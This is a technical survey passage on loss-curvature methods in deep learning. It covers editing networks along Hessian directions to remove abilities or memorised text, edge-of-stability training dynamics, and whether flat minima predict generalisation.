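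The formula works only if the two sets of eigenvectors are reasonably distinct. Suppose each ability has a single steep direction, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. After the projection, a unit step keeps 64% of the curvature for the ability to be damaged and none for the other. With a cosine of 0.99, it keeps only 2%, so damaging the first ability would require a step about seven times as long as without the projection, and the quadratic approximation might not hold that far out for either ability.

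When the steering targeted pattern recognition, the loss on pure patterns rose well above the loss on pure digits, and the reverse happened when it targeted digit recognition. The loss on mixed images lay between the two, below their average. The researchers also reported that the leading eigenvectors of the two abilities were independent. A variant that started from only one pure dataset and damaged the known ability in order to expose the other worked less well.

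The researchers could not simply sort the eigenvectors of the mixed-image Hessian into two groups. For a network trained on modular addition, they developed a search that needed no labels for the abilities. It pushed the weights away from the minimum along Hessian directions until one of the network's parts, each of which handled one frequency, failed. All the parts were intact after 10 units of movement, and one had failed after 15. The researchers expected this method to transfer to large models less well than the others.

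The digit-and-pattern task suited the method unusually well, because its designers knew the two abilities in advance and could produce images that used only one of them. The extra pretraining also taught the network each ability separately, which may have made them easier to separate. No obvious dataset isolates a language model's tendency to agree with a user, and that tendency probably shares many weights with ordinary language skills. The researchers hoped that the method would disable the whole mechanism behind an ability, but losses on three sets of images cannot establish this, because a remaining part might affect only other inputs.

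### Removing low-curvature weights

The digit-and-pattern edit moved the weights along steep directions. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed weight components along flatter directions. They wanted to stop a language model from reciting its training data while preserving its other abilities.

They used K-FAC, the approximation that gives every eigenvector of a layer's curvature as a product $wu^\top$ of an output pattern and an input pattern. Any weight matrix can then be written as

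$$W=\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,w_iu_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=w_i^\top W u_j$$

and the curvature of each component is the product of two eigenvalues, $\nu_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components by curvature, kept the highest until they accounted for 60% of the total, and set the other coefficients to zero. This moves the weights a distance $|C_{ij}|$ along each removed eigenvector, however large that is. The removed components still held up to 40% of the estimated curvature, so they were flat only in comparison with the others.

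In their main experiment, Merullo and colleagues edited two weight matrices in each of three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. They collected 1,000 training passages that the model could recite, prompting it with the first 64 tokens of each and testing it on the next 48. They used half of the passages to choose which layers to edit and how strongly, and the other half for testing. They also tested the model on famous quotations, which they had not used to make those choices.

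| | Exact recitation of training passages | Exact recitation of quotations | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| K-FAC edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Truncated SVD of weight matrices | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

BalancedSubnet is an earlier method that takes examples of text to forget and learns which weights to switch off. It did almost as well on the kind of passage in those examples but much worse on the quotations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the increase in perplexity from the K-FAC edit corresponds to a rise of about 0.18 in that loss.

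The truncated SVD result weakens the case that curvature itself is what matters. This edit removed the smallest singular components of a few weight matrices without computing any curvature, and it nearly matched the K-FAC edit. The gap was wider on the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of quotations remained after the K-FAC edit and 40% after the SVD edit. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the small singular components may happen to lie along flat directions, but they did not test this directly.

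The edit also worked on an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the network gave the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on the validation images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

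### Arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The language model's other abilities suffered unequally. The table gives scores out of 100 on a selection of benchmarks.

| Task | Original | K-FAC edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
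| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

In one mathematics problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original, reached $20+80+160$, and answered 220 instead of 260. It also lost more accuracy on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on questions about which band a singer leads changed by only a few points, while accuracy on questions about company chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original.

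The model's activations partly predicted this ranking. In the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, recited passages activated the flatter half of the components more strongly than ordinary text did. Simple arithmetic also activated these components strongly, while questions that came with a source text activated them much less.

This does not settle whether the model memorises arithmetic. It might store answers such as $30+60=90$, or compute them with precise mechanisms that little of its text requires. Either would produce low average curvature. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and add that memorised text may resurface with further training. Goodfire, the interpretability company that did the work, acknowledges in its summary, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, that the edit can be heavy-handed and may miss some memorised examples.

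### How memorisation can be both sharp and flat

The loss on a memorised example can curve sharply along a direction that is nearly flat in the loss averaged over the whole dataset. This is why an edit can remove memorised examples by deleting flat components, even though earlier research associated such examples with high curvature. Suppose a model has memorised one of 10,000 examples using a direction that no other example uses, and the loss on that example has a curvature of 1,000 along it. The average curvature along this direction is only 0.1, compared with 1 along a direction used for a general skill, where every example has a curvature of 1.

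| Direction | Curvature of the memorised example's loss | Curvature of the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised example | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| General skill | 1 | 1 |

The memorised direction is 1,000 times steeper than the general one on the single example, but 10 times flatter when averaged over the dataset. If the model memorises many examples in different directions, each direction stays flat on average, and removing all the flat directions removes most of the memories.

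Averaging dilutes the directions of individual examples in the Gauss-Newton matrix that Merullo and colleagues used. They describe these directions as largely cancelling, but contributions to this matrix are never negative and so cannot cancel. An example's contribution grows with the number of times it appears in the data, so the dilution argument applies best to rare memories. This also explains why common facts survived the edit better than rare ones.

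### Adding new knowledge in flat directions

Other methods change a model along flat directions to preserve its existing abilities. *CrispEdit* (2026) projects the gradients of each edit onto directions in which the loss on those abilities has low curvature, using K-FAC to make this practical for large models. *CurvDelta* (2026) keeps the total weight change within a fixed low-curvature subspace throughout further training. In tests on mathematics, programming and unlearning, it improved the trade-off between changing the model and preserving its abilities. Its theoretical guarantee is local and weakens as the weight change or the remaining curvature grows.

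These methods and the memorisation edit are compatible only if the data used to estimate curvature cover everything that should be preserved. A direction can be flat on general text and still encode a rare fact or a piece of arithmetic. A new edit along that direction would barely change the average loss but could erase the fact or the arithmetic.

### When gradient descent overshoots

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g$. On a quadratic loss, if the weights are a distance $c$ from the minimum along an eigenvector, the gradient along it is $\lambda c$. One step therefore gives

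$$c \;\to\; (1-\eta\lambda)\,c$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the displacement along a direction with $\lambda=50$ halves at every step. At $\lambda=150$ it also halves, but it changes sign each time because the step overshoots. At $\lambda=200$ the weights jump back and forth without settling, and at $\lambda=210$ the displacement grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. The displacement shrinks only when $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. A direction with $\lambda=0.1$ is stable but needs about 700 steps to halve its displacement.

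Under classical theory, the learning rate $\eta$ should therefore stay well below $2/\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found that gradient descent on the full dataset usually ends up at this limit. The sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods.

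The two-weight network shows how training can survive past the limit. If $k = 5\eta(ab-1)$, one step of gradient descent changes the weights to $a-kb$ and $b-ka$, and so

$$a^2-b^2 \;\to\; (1-k^2)\,(a^2-b^2)$$

The sharpness of the valley floor, where $ab=1$, is $5\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4}$, so reducing the imbalance between the weights reduces the sharpness. With $\eta=0.19$, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 10.5. Training starts at $a=1.5$ and $b=0.673$, where the sharpness of the floor is 13.4, and the error in $ab$ then grows from 0.01 to more than 0.6. The large errors shrink the imbalance, and after 12 steps the sharpness of the floor is 10.4. The oscillation then dies away. Under a quadratic model, training would diverge, because the curvature is fixed.

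### Small and large batches

Most training uses small random batches, whose curvature varies. If the curvature along one direction has average $\lambda$ and variance $\sigma^2/B$ over batches of $B$ examples, a step multiplies the average squared displacement by $(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\eta^2\sigma^2/B$. It stays bounded only if

$$\eta < \frac{2\lambda}{\lambda^2+\sigma^2/B}$$

For $\lambda=100$ and $\sigma=300$, the largest stable learning rate is 0.0198 with batches of 1,024, close to the full-data limit of 0.02. With one example per batch, it is only 0.002. When batches are small, stability depends mainly on the ratio $\eta/B$.

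Two studies looked for these limits in language models in 2026. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues) compared real training with training on a quadratic approximation, after correcting for negative curvature. In one run, the approximation was stable at the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times that rate. This edge of stability was common across models of up to 787 million parameters, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough or the batch size fell below a threshold.

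Meterez and colleagues reached a different conclusion about small batches. They multiplied both the learning rate and the batch size of their language model by factors from 1/4 to 4, and recorded which combinations diverged on a Gauss-Newton quadratic. With batches of 1 and 64 sequences, divergence depended on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, while with batches of 1,024 it depended only on the learning rate. Halving the learning rate always gave a stable run, so the rate used in training was at most twice the stable limit.

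Meterez and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Cai and colleagues' short tests, which ran for at most 50 steps. At small batch sizes, 50 steps cover very little text, so a slow instability may not appear. Meterez and colleagues' own test is also limited, because they removed the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature. Without this filtering, nearly every setting diverged after a single spike.

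### Training only along steep or flat directions

In classifiers trained with stochastic gradient descent, the gradient soon lies almost entirely in the space spanned by the top Hessian eigenvectors, one per class. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* reported this in 2018 and suggested that a network might learn by moving only within that small space.

To test the idea, Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment. Once more than 95% of the gradient's length lay in the top space, they projected every further update onto that space, recomputing the eigenvectors at each step. The training loss stopped falling and eventually rose slightly. When they instead removed the top components from every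 update, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. The networks were still far from fully trained when the updates were changed. The convolutional network, for example, had a training accuracy of about 53%.

A quadratic loss with two weights explains the result:

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2)$$

At $x=0.01$ and $y=0.5$, the gradient is $(10, 0.5)$, so more than 99% of its length is along the steep direction $x$, even though $y$ accounts for 71% of the loss. Random batches keep moving $x$ slightly away from zero, and because the slope is steep, each small move produces a large gradient that only undoes the noise. Lasting progress comes from the small, consistent gradient along $y$.

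Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise by switching a network from random batches to the full dataset. The gradient left the top space almost immediately and returned when they switched back. Full-data training at the edge of stability also produced gradients in the top space, but there the cause was overshooting. Updates confined to that space again failed to reduce the loss. The same happened with momentum and with Adam. In the transformer, Adam with momentum moved the weights along the flatter directions at an effective learning rate of about 2.7, compared with 0.01 for plain gradient descent, and reduced the loss much faster.

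The steep directions still matter for stability. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, removed the components along the top eigenvectors from the start of training. At a learning rate of 0.01, a fully connected network reached 38% to 40% test accuracy on a CIFAR-10 subset, about the same as ordinary training. At 0.1, ordinary training reached 41%, while accuracy with the components removed ranged from 20% to 41%, depending on how many eigenvectors they removed and how much data they used to find them.

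Without the steep components, the sharpness kept growing instead of levelling off, and training at high learning rates often diverged. In the two-weight network, oscillations across the valley reduce the sharpness, so the sharpness may have kept growing because the optimiser no longer moved across the valley. Zakarin and Singh also varied the size of the steep and flat components separately. Larger flat components gave lower training loss, but the best test accuracy came when the steep components were relatively large.

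### How long the approximations predict training

The stability results concern a network's immediate surroundings. Meterez and colleagues' linear and quadratic (Gauss-Newton) versions of the network show how far a local description holds over a real training run. The table adds two other batch sizes and more starting points to the earlier figures, which were for batches of 64. Each entry is the percentage of the whole run for which the version predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10%, and the maximum is 10.

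| Batch size | Approximation | From 10% | From 30% | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linear | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

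Neither approximation stays useful for long in the first third of training, when the behavioural gradients change quickly. From the 70% point, the linear approximation stays useful for between 3.5% and 7.7% of the run, and the quadratic one for between 1% and 4.8%. *The Role of Parameter Jacobians in the Stability of Network Outputs* (Jeong, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical bounds on the effect of freezing some parameter directions in a linearised model with squared error. These bounds apply to a real network only while the linearisation holds.

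The quadratic results depend on using the Gauss-Newton matrix. Cai and colleagues found that a quadratic built from the full Hessian diverged at every learning rate, while real training remained stable. Along an eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue, each step of plain gradient descent on the quadratic multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$, which is always greater than 1. If the sharpness is at the limit $2/\eta$ and the most negative eigenvalue is a twentieth as large in magnitude, the factor is 1.1, and the displacement grows nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps. In the real network, the loss soon stops curving downwards, as in Alain and colleagues' tests.

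The approximations' success late in training also depended on the learning rate, which fell to a tenth of its peak during these runs. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to the point of expansion. When Meterez and colleagues instead held the learning rate constant and averaged the weights over recent steps, the approximations tracked real training very poorly, even at the end.

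## Does curvature at the trained weights predict generalisation?

Curvature can rank networks by their error on new data when they were trained with nearly the same recipe. The ranking often fails when the recipes differ, and deliberately reducing curvature does not reliably improve generalisation.

### The flatness hypothesis

In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. The idea became popular twenty years later. According to *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026), Keskar and colleagues found that large training batches tend to lead to sharp minima and small batches to flatter ones. The large-batch networks also did worse on new data.

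One argument that flatter minima generalise better is that they tolerate larger errors in the weights. The loss on new data differs slightly from the training loss, so its minimum lies at slightly different weights. If the trained weights are 0.1 away from that minimum along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss on new data is about $0.005\lambda$ above its minimum. That is 0.05 for a curvature of 10 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100.

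The other argument is based on volume, since a wide basin contains more low-loss weights than a narrow one. *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) connects this to PAC-Bayesian bounds, which put an upper limit on the loss on new data for weights drawn at random from a distribution around the solution. The bound is tighter when the distribution can be wide without raising the training loss.

The tolerance argument assumes that the two minima are equally far apart in steep and flat directions. Standard statistical theory, which Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025) review in *Flatness After All?*, gives a different answer for a calibrated model, meaning one whose predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. With $n$ training examples, and some further conditions, the error in the weights along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ has variance of about $1/(n\lambda)$. The expected rise in loss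 is then

$$\tfrac12\,\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n\lambda} = \frac{1}{2n}$$

for every direction, steep or flat. Steep directions tolerate less error, but the data also determine the weights more precisely along them. Shoham and colleagues add that someone who wants to estimate the weights themselves should prefer a sharp minimum.

### Measures of flatness

Comparing two networks requires reducing each one's eigenvalues to a single number, most commonly the top eigenvalue or the trace. The log-determinant, the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms, corresponds to the volume argument, because a quadratic basin's volume is proportional to $\prod_i\lambda_i^{-1/2}$. The log-determinant diverges if any eigenvalue is zero, so people usually add a small constant to each eigenvalue. Other measures summarise the shape of the spectral density, such as how quickly the eigenvalues decay.

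Shoham and colleagues propose the soft rank,

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the weight-decay coefficient. A direction much steeper than $\kappa$ counts as one, and a direction much flatter than $\kappa$ counts as almost nothing. For the calibrated model above, they prove that the expected generalisation gap, the loss on new data minus the training loss, approaches the soft rank divided by $n$. A soft rank of 5,000 with 50,000 training examples would mean a gap of about 0.1.

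### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that curvature can change while the network's function stays the same. For example, the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ fits perfectly when $ab=1$. The weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same output on every input, so they must generalise equally well even though the curvature at the two points differs.

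| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (2, ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue | 10 | 21.25 |
| Trace | 10 | 21.25 |
| Log-determinant, with 0.01 added to each eigenvalue | −2.30 | −1.55 |
| Soft rank, with κ = 0.01 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 2 | 4.25 |

With weights (10, 0.1), the top eigenvalue would be 500. Dinh and colleagues prove that the same happens in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If a minimum has a non-zero Hessian, multiplying one layer's weights by a large enough constant and dividing the other's by the same constant can raise the top eigenvalue above any chosen number. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can grow at once.

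The objection also applies to volume. In the same one-hidden-layer networks, the connected region where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum has infinite volume around every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers. In the two-weight network, this region is a strip along the curve $ab=1$, which narrows as it extends but still has infinite area. The local learning coefficient avoids the problem, since it is ½ at both pairs of weights in the table.

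The objection refutes the claim that a sharp minimum must generalise badly, but it does not show that training reaches sharp minima that generalise well. Shoham and colleagues note that weight decay penalises rescaled weights even when rescaling leaves the loss unchanged. For example, (2, ½) has more than twice the squared length of (1, 1). Along the curve $ab=1$, the top eigenvalue is exactly five times the squared length, so a correlation between sharpness and error in such networks could reflect a correlation between weight size and error.

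### Scale-invariant measures

A more direct reply is to change the measure. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, lets each weight move by an amount proportional to its own size and records how much the loss rises. At a minimum, and for small movements, the worst-case version depends on the top eigenvalue of

$$H\odot|\theta||\theta|^\top$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. For the two-weight network, all four entries of this matrix are 5 whenever $ab=1$, so its top eigenvalue is 10 at both (1, 1) and (2, ½).

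Adaptive sharpness still falls when a classifier becomes more confident without changing its decisions. One remedy is to divide each example's logits by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

### Correlation within and across set-ups

Jiang and colleagues (2020) found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalisation across many networks trained on two small image datasets. Dziugaite and colleagues objected the same year that the study's protocol could hide cases where a measure fails.

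In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) then tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training examples. They measured Kendall's rank correlation between sharpness and test error, which is 1 if the two put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. The flatness hypothesis predicts a positive value.

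| Models | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP image models, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, length of training, augmentation and others | Not useful on ImageNet; negative on altered versions of it |
| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
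| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and others | Strong within groups; 0.30 and −0.36 overall, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | Same as for ResNet-18 | Not strongly positive even within groups; −0.68 for one measure |

The ResNet-18 result shows why researchers can reach opposite conclusions from similar experiments. Suppose three networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%. Three others, trained with augmentation, have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Within each group, sharper networks have higher test error, but the Kendall rank correlation over all six is −0.2. Choosing the flattest network would give twice the error of the best one.

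Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mainly tracked the learning rate, with larger rates giving flatter networks. Flatness therefore accompanies better generalisation when large learning rates improve generalisation, as they often do for ResNets trained from scratch. In the fine-tuned CLIP models, large learning rates destroyed useful features from the original training, so the flatter models did worse on altered images. The BERT models shared a single set-up and differed only in seed. Their errors on one test set ranged from 45% to 95%, and sharpness did not predict them.

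Even in a model simple enough to solve, no single curvature measure predicts generalisation for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied a linear predictor whose coefficients are products $u_iv_i$ of two weights. With suitable rescaling and uncorrelated inputs, the trace measure equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the top-eigenvalue measure equals the largest absolute coefficient. For the coefficients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), the trace measure gives 1 and 1.2, while the top-eigenvalue measure gives 1 and 0.6. Choosing the predictor with the lower trace measure therefore favours using few inputs, while choosing by the top-eigenvalue measure favours spreading weight across inputs. Which kind of predictor generalises better depends on how the data were generated.

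The top eigenvalue also depends on the dataset in ways unrelated to a network's quality. For linear networks trained as classifiers with squared error, *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* derives a direct relation between sharpness and the share of examples in the largest class. A difference in sharpness between a balanced and an unbalanced dataset would therefore partly reflect their class proportions.

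*A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) examines networks for biological prediction, all with two hidden layers of 256 units. The rank correlation between the top eigenvalue and the error on deployment data was −0.05 in one set-up and −0.76 in another, where the networks had to extrapolate to new values of biological fitness. In the second set-up, sharper networks clearly had lower error. The top eigenvalue was typically only 12% to 14% of the trace, but measuring the rest of the curvature did not help predict the error.

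### Criteria based on the shape of the spectrum

Some recent work considers the whole spectrum. Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, classifies spectra as mainly positive or mainly negative using the ratio of the most negative eigenvalue to the largest positive one. This ratio is about −1 at random initial weights, where the spectrum is symmetric, and usually rises towards zero during training. Gabdullin calls a spectrum mainly positive if the ratio is above −0.6, and argues that Hessian-based criteria for generalisation apply only to such spectra.

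A vision transformer from earlier work prompted the distinction. Its spectrum was mainly negative, a sign of poor training under Gabdullin's earlier criteria, yet it reached 88% accuracy on ImageNet and 82% on a newer version of the test set. To find the cause, Gabdullin trained a ResNet and a small vision transformer on CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, after removing the images the two datasets share, and tested them on CIFAR-10. Plain SGD, SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam, all gave mainly positive spectra. The spectrum became mainly negative only for the transformer trained with AdaHessian, an optimiser that rescales gradients using an estimate of curvature, and then only at some epochs. That transformer's test accuracy was 49%, within the range of 43% to 54% for the other optimisers.

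Gabdullin concludes that mainly negative spectra arise when an optimiser heavily manipulates the gradients, and suspects gradient clipping in the original transformer but could not verify it. Gabdullin also says the spectrum is distorted because the optimiser and the Hessian calculation use different gradients. This part of the explanation is doubtful, because the Hessian at given weights is the same whichever optimiser reached them. A mainly negative spectrum more plausibly means that the optimiser stopped at weights where the training loss still curves steeply downwards in some directions.

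The same experiments show a weakness of the top eigenvalue as a predictor of generalisation. When training continued after accuracy had levelled off, the eigenvalues shrank towards zero while test accuracy barely changed. Growing confidence would shrink them in this way under cross-entropy, as it did in the two-weight classifier. The flattest saved ResNet was therefore a late one, from epoch 1,000, with 55.4% test accuracy. Choosing by the ratio picked epoch 300, with 56.9%. For the transformer, the two methods gave 56.4% and 56.8%, which is too close to favour either.

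Gabdullin's other criteria compare the spectrum on the training data with the spectrum on a new dataset. They can detect a mismatch, but computing the full Hessian on the new data requires its labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure accuracy directly.

Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Overlooked Hessian Structure*, measure how quickly the Hessian's eigenvalues decay. They report that in well-trained convolutional networks and language models the eigenvalues follow a power law, as in the results of Meterez and colleagues, with the $k$-th largest roughly proportional to $k^{-s}$. Unlike the top eigenvalue and the trace, $s$ does not change when every eigenvalue is multiplied by the same constant.

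Tang and colleagues report that this power-law structure effectively predicts a language model's generalisation during training, while standard sharpness measures, which often work on convolutional networks, become "nearly useless". In their abstract on ByteDance's research site, they claim more cautiously that the structure can often predict generalisation "in some occasions". Another reason for caution is that the spectrum of Meterez and colleagues' language model changed little in the second half of training, while the loss was still falling, so its exponent could not have tracked much of that improvement.

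It is also unclear why the exponent $s$ should matter for new data. *Spectral Asymptotics of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2026) writes $s$ as the product of two exponents, one for how curvature relates to the gradients and one for how fast the gradients' effective rank decays. The first is close to 2 for most convolutional layers but deviates from 2 in transformers. This factorisation explains the value of $s$ but does not link it to generalisation.

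### Does flatness cause generalisation?

Flatness and generalisation could be correlated because a third factor, such as the learning rate, affects both. Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, propose that instability at large learning rates pushes training into flatter regions, where the network generalises better. They trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST with full-batch gradient descent. In one episode, the sharpness reached the stability limit of $2/\eta$ at epoch 131. The weights then oscillated more and more widely until the curvature dropped suddenly near epoch 149, and training was stable again by epoch 154. Suppressing updates along the unstable eigenvectors restored stability, which supports their account of how the oscillations start.

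They attribute the drop to the leading eigenvectors rotating away from the steepest directions, which they do more at larger learning rates. The two-weight network is the simplest case in their theory. At (2, ½) its leading eigenvector is about (0.24, 0.97). As the weights become balanced, this rotates to (0.71, 0.71) and the top eigenvalue falls from 21.25 to 10. But the network computes the same function at both points, so here the flattening has no effect on generalisation.

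In larger networks, instability could also lead to a different function. Wang and Roberts report that a larger learning rate improves generalisation only once it is large enough to cause instability, and that a large rate early in training helps even if it later falls. Both findings fit their theory, but they do not isolate the effect of flatness, because a larger learning rate changes the whole path of training.

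A cleaner test is to change flatness directly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) estimates which weights within a chosen radius have the highest loss, then updates the network to lower the loss there. It often improves accuracy, which many people have taken as evidence that flatter minima generalise better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that this inference is unreliable. For some two-layer ReLU networks and data, flatness provably implies generalisation. For others, some of the flattest networks generalise poorly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalise poorly but the algorithms still find ones that generalise well, so something other than flatness must explain their success.

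Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, applied SAM to grokking, the delayed generalisation that Lin's network also showed. Small transformers learned addition modulo 97 or 113, with five random seeds per condition. SAM alone produced much flatter networks that still only memorised the training pairs, so flatness was not enough to cause generalisation in this task. Weight decay alone did lead to generalisation, and adding SAM to it brought generalisation up to four times sooner, counted in epochs. The speedup in computation is at most about twofold, since SAM needs at least twice the computation of plain gradient descent, as Holland and Nakatani note in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*.

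Harwani also constructs two ReLU networks that fit the same training data exactly. Inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the target is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit per training example, which is active only on that example. The generalising network can have as few as four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. With $d=10$, 100 training examples, and Harwani's scale parameter set to 1, the constructions give these values for the mean squared-error loss with the factor of one half:

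| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 100 | 4 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 12 | 12 |
| Top eigenvalue | 0.12 | At least 1 |
| Squared length of the weight vector | 9,200 | 16 |
| Output on the 924 other inputs | Always 0 | Always correct |

Harwani proves that the two networks' traces are always equal at a given scale, so the trace cannot distinguish them. The top eigenvalue ranks them the wrong way round because it is larger in the generalising network, where many examples depend on the same few weights and their contributions add up. In the memorising network, each example has its own weights, so the curvature spreads evenly over 100 directions. The length of the weight vector ranks the networks correctly, which fits the effect of weight decay in the experiments.

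Harwani explains the speed-up by showing that a memorising solution can be stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM once its weights are small enough. That does not explain why training would converge to a generalising solution of the same scale, which is sharper than the memorising one in this example.

### Are behavioural gradients a better guide?

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that people studying flatness use the wrong matrix. It claims that the loss's own derivatives have little to do with generalisation and that the information is in $J$, whose kernel, $JJ^\top$, is a standard tool for modelling how networks generalise. The post makes exceptions for networks whose $J$ is zero and for those with saturated components that block the gradient.

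Gabdullin's late-training results support part of this. The Hessian's eigenvalues shrank while accuracy stayed the same, as they would if confidence had reduced the loss's curvature. But the loss's derivatives do matter for the gap between training and test loss. Shoham and colleagues show that for an uncalibrated model, this gap depends on the soft rank multiplied by the ratio of the model's actual errors to its uncertainty. An overfitted network makes almost no errors on its training data, so the ratio is close to zero there, but it can be very large on new data if the network makes confident mistakes. They conclude that the gap cannot be determined from training data alone in that case.

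For squared error at a perfect fit, the Hessian $H$ is $J^\top J$ up to a constant, so $J$ and $H$ contain the same curvature information, but $J$ also links it to individual examples. In Harwani's memorising network, the behavioural gradients of any two training examples have an inner product of zero, so to first order, training on one doesn't change the output on the other. In the generalising network, the average inner product between examples with the same first two numbers is about 4. Zero inner products between examples are a warning sign of memorisation that the trace and top eigenvalue of $H$ don't provide.

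However, the kernel does not always depend on the trained weights. For a linear model $f(x)=wx$, the behavioural gradient is just $x$, so $J$ is the same whether $w$ fits well or badly. In that case $J$ describes how the model would learn, but not whether it has learned the right function.

A more basic limit is that a $J$ computed on training inputs does not determine the outputs on other inputs. For example, one could add to Harwani's generalising network one hidden unit for each of the 924 unseen inputs, active only on that input, with an output weight that reverses the network's answer. These units are inactive on the training data, so they add only zero columns to $J$ and zero eigenvalues to the Hessian. The training loss, the singular values of $J$ and the non-zero curvature do not change, but the network is now wrong on every unseen input.

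Computing $J$ on new inputs would reveal the added units without needing labels. The inner products between the gradients for new and training examples also measure how much training on one would change the output on the other. In the memorising network, no unit is active on a new input, so these inner products are all zero, and further gradient descent on the same training examples would leave the outputs on new inputs at zero. Non-zero inner products show that training can influence the outputs on new inputs, but checking that it moves them in the right direction still requires labels.
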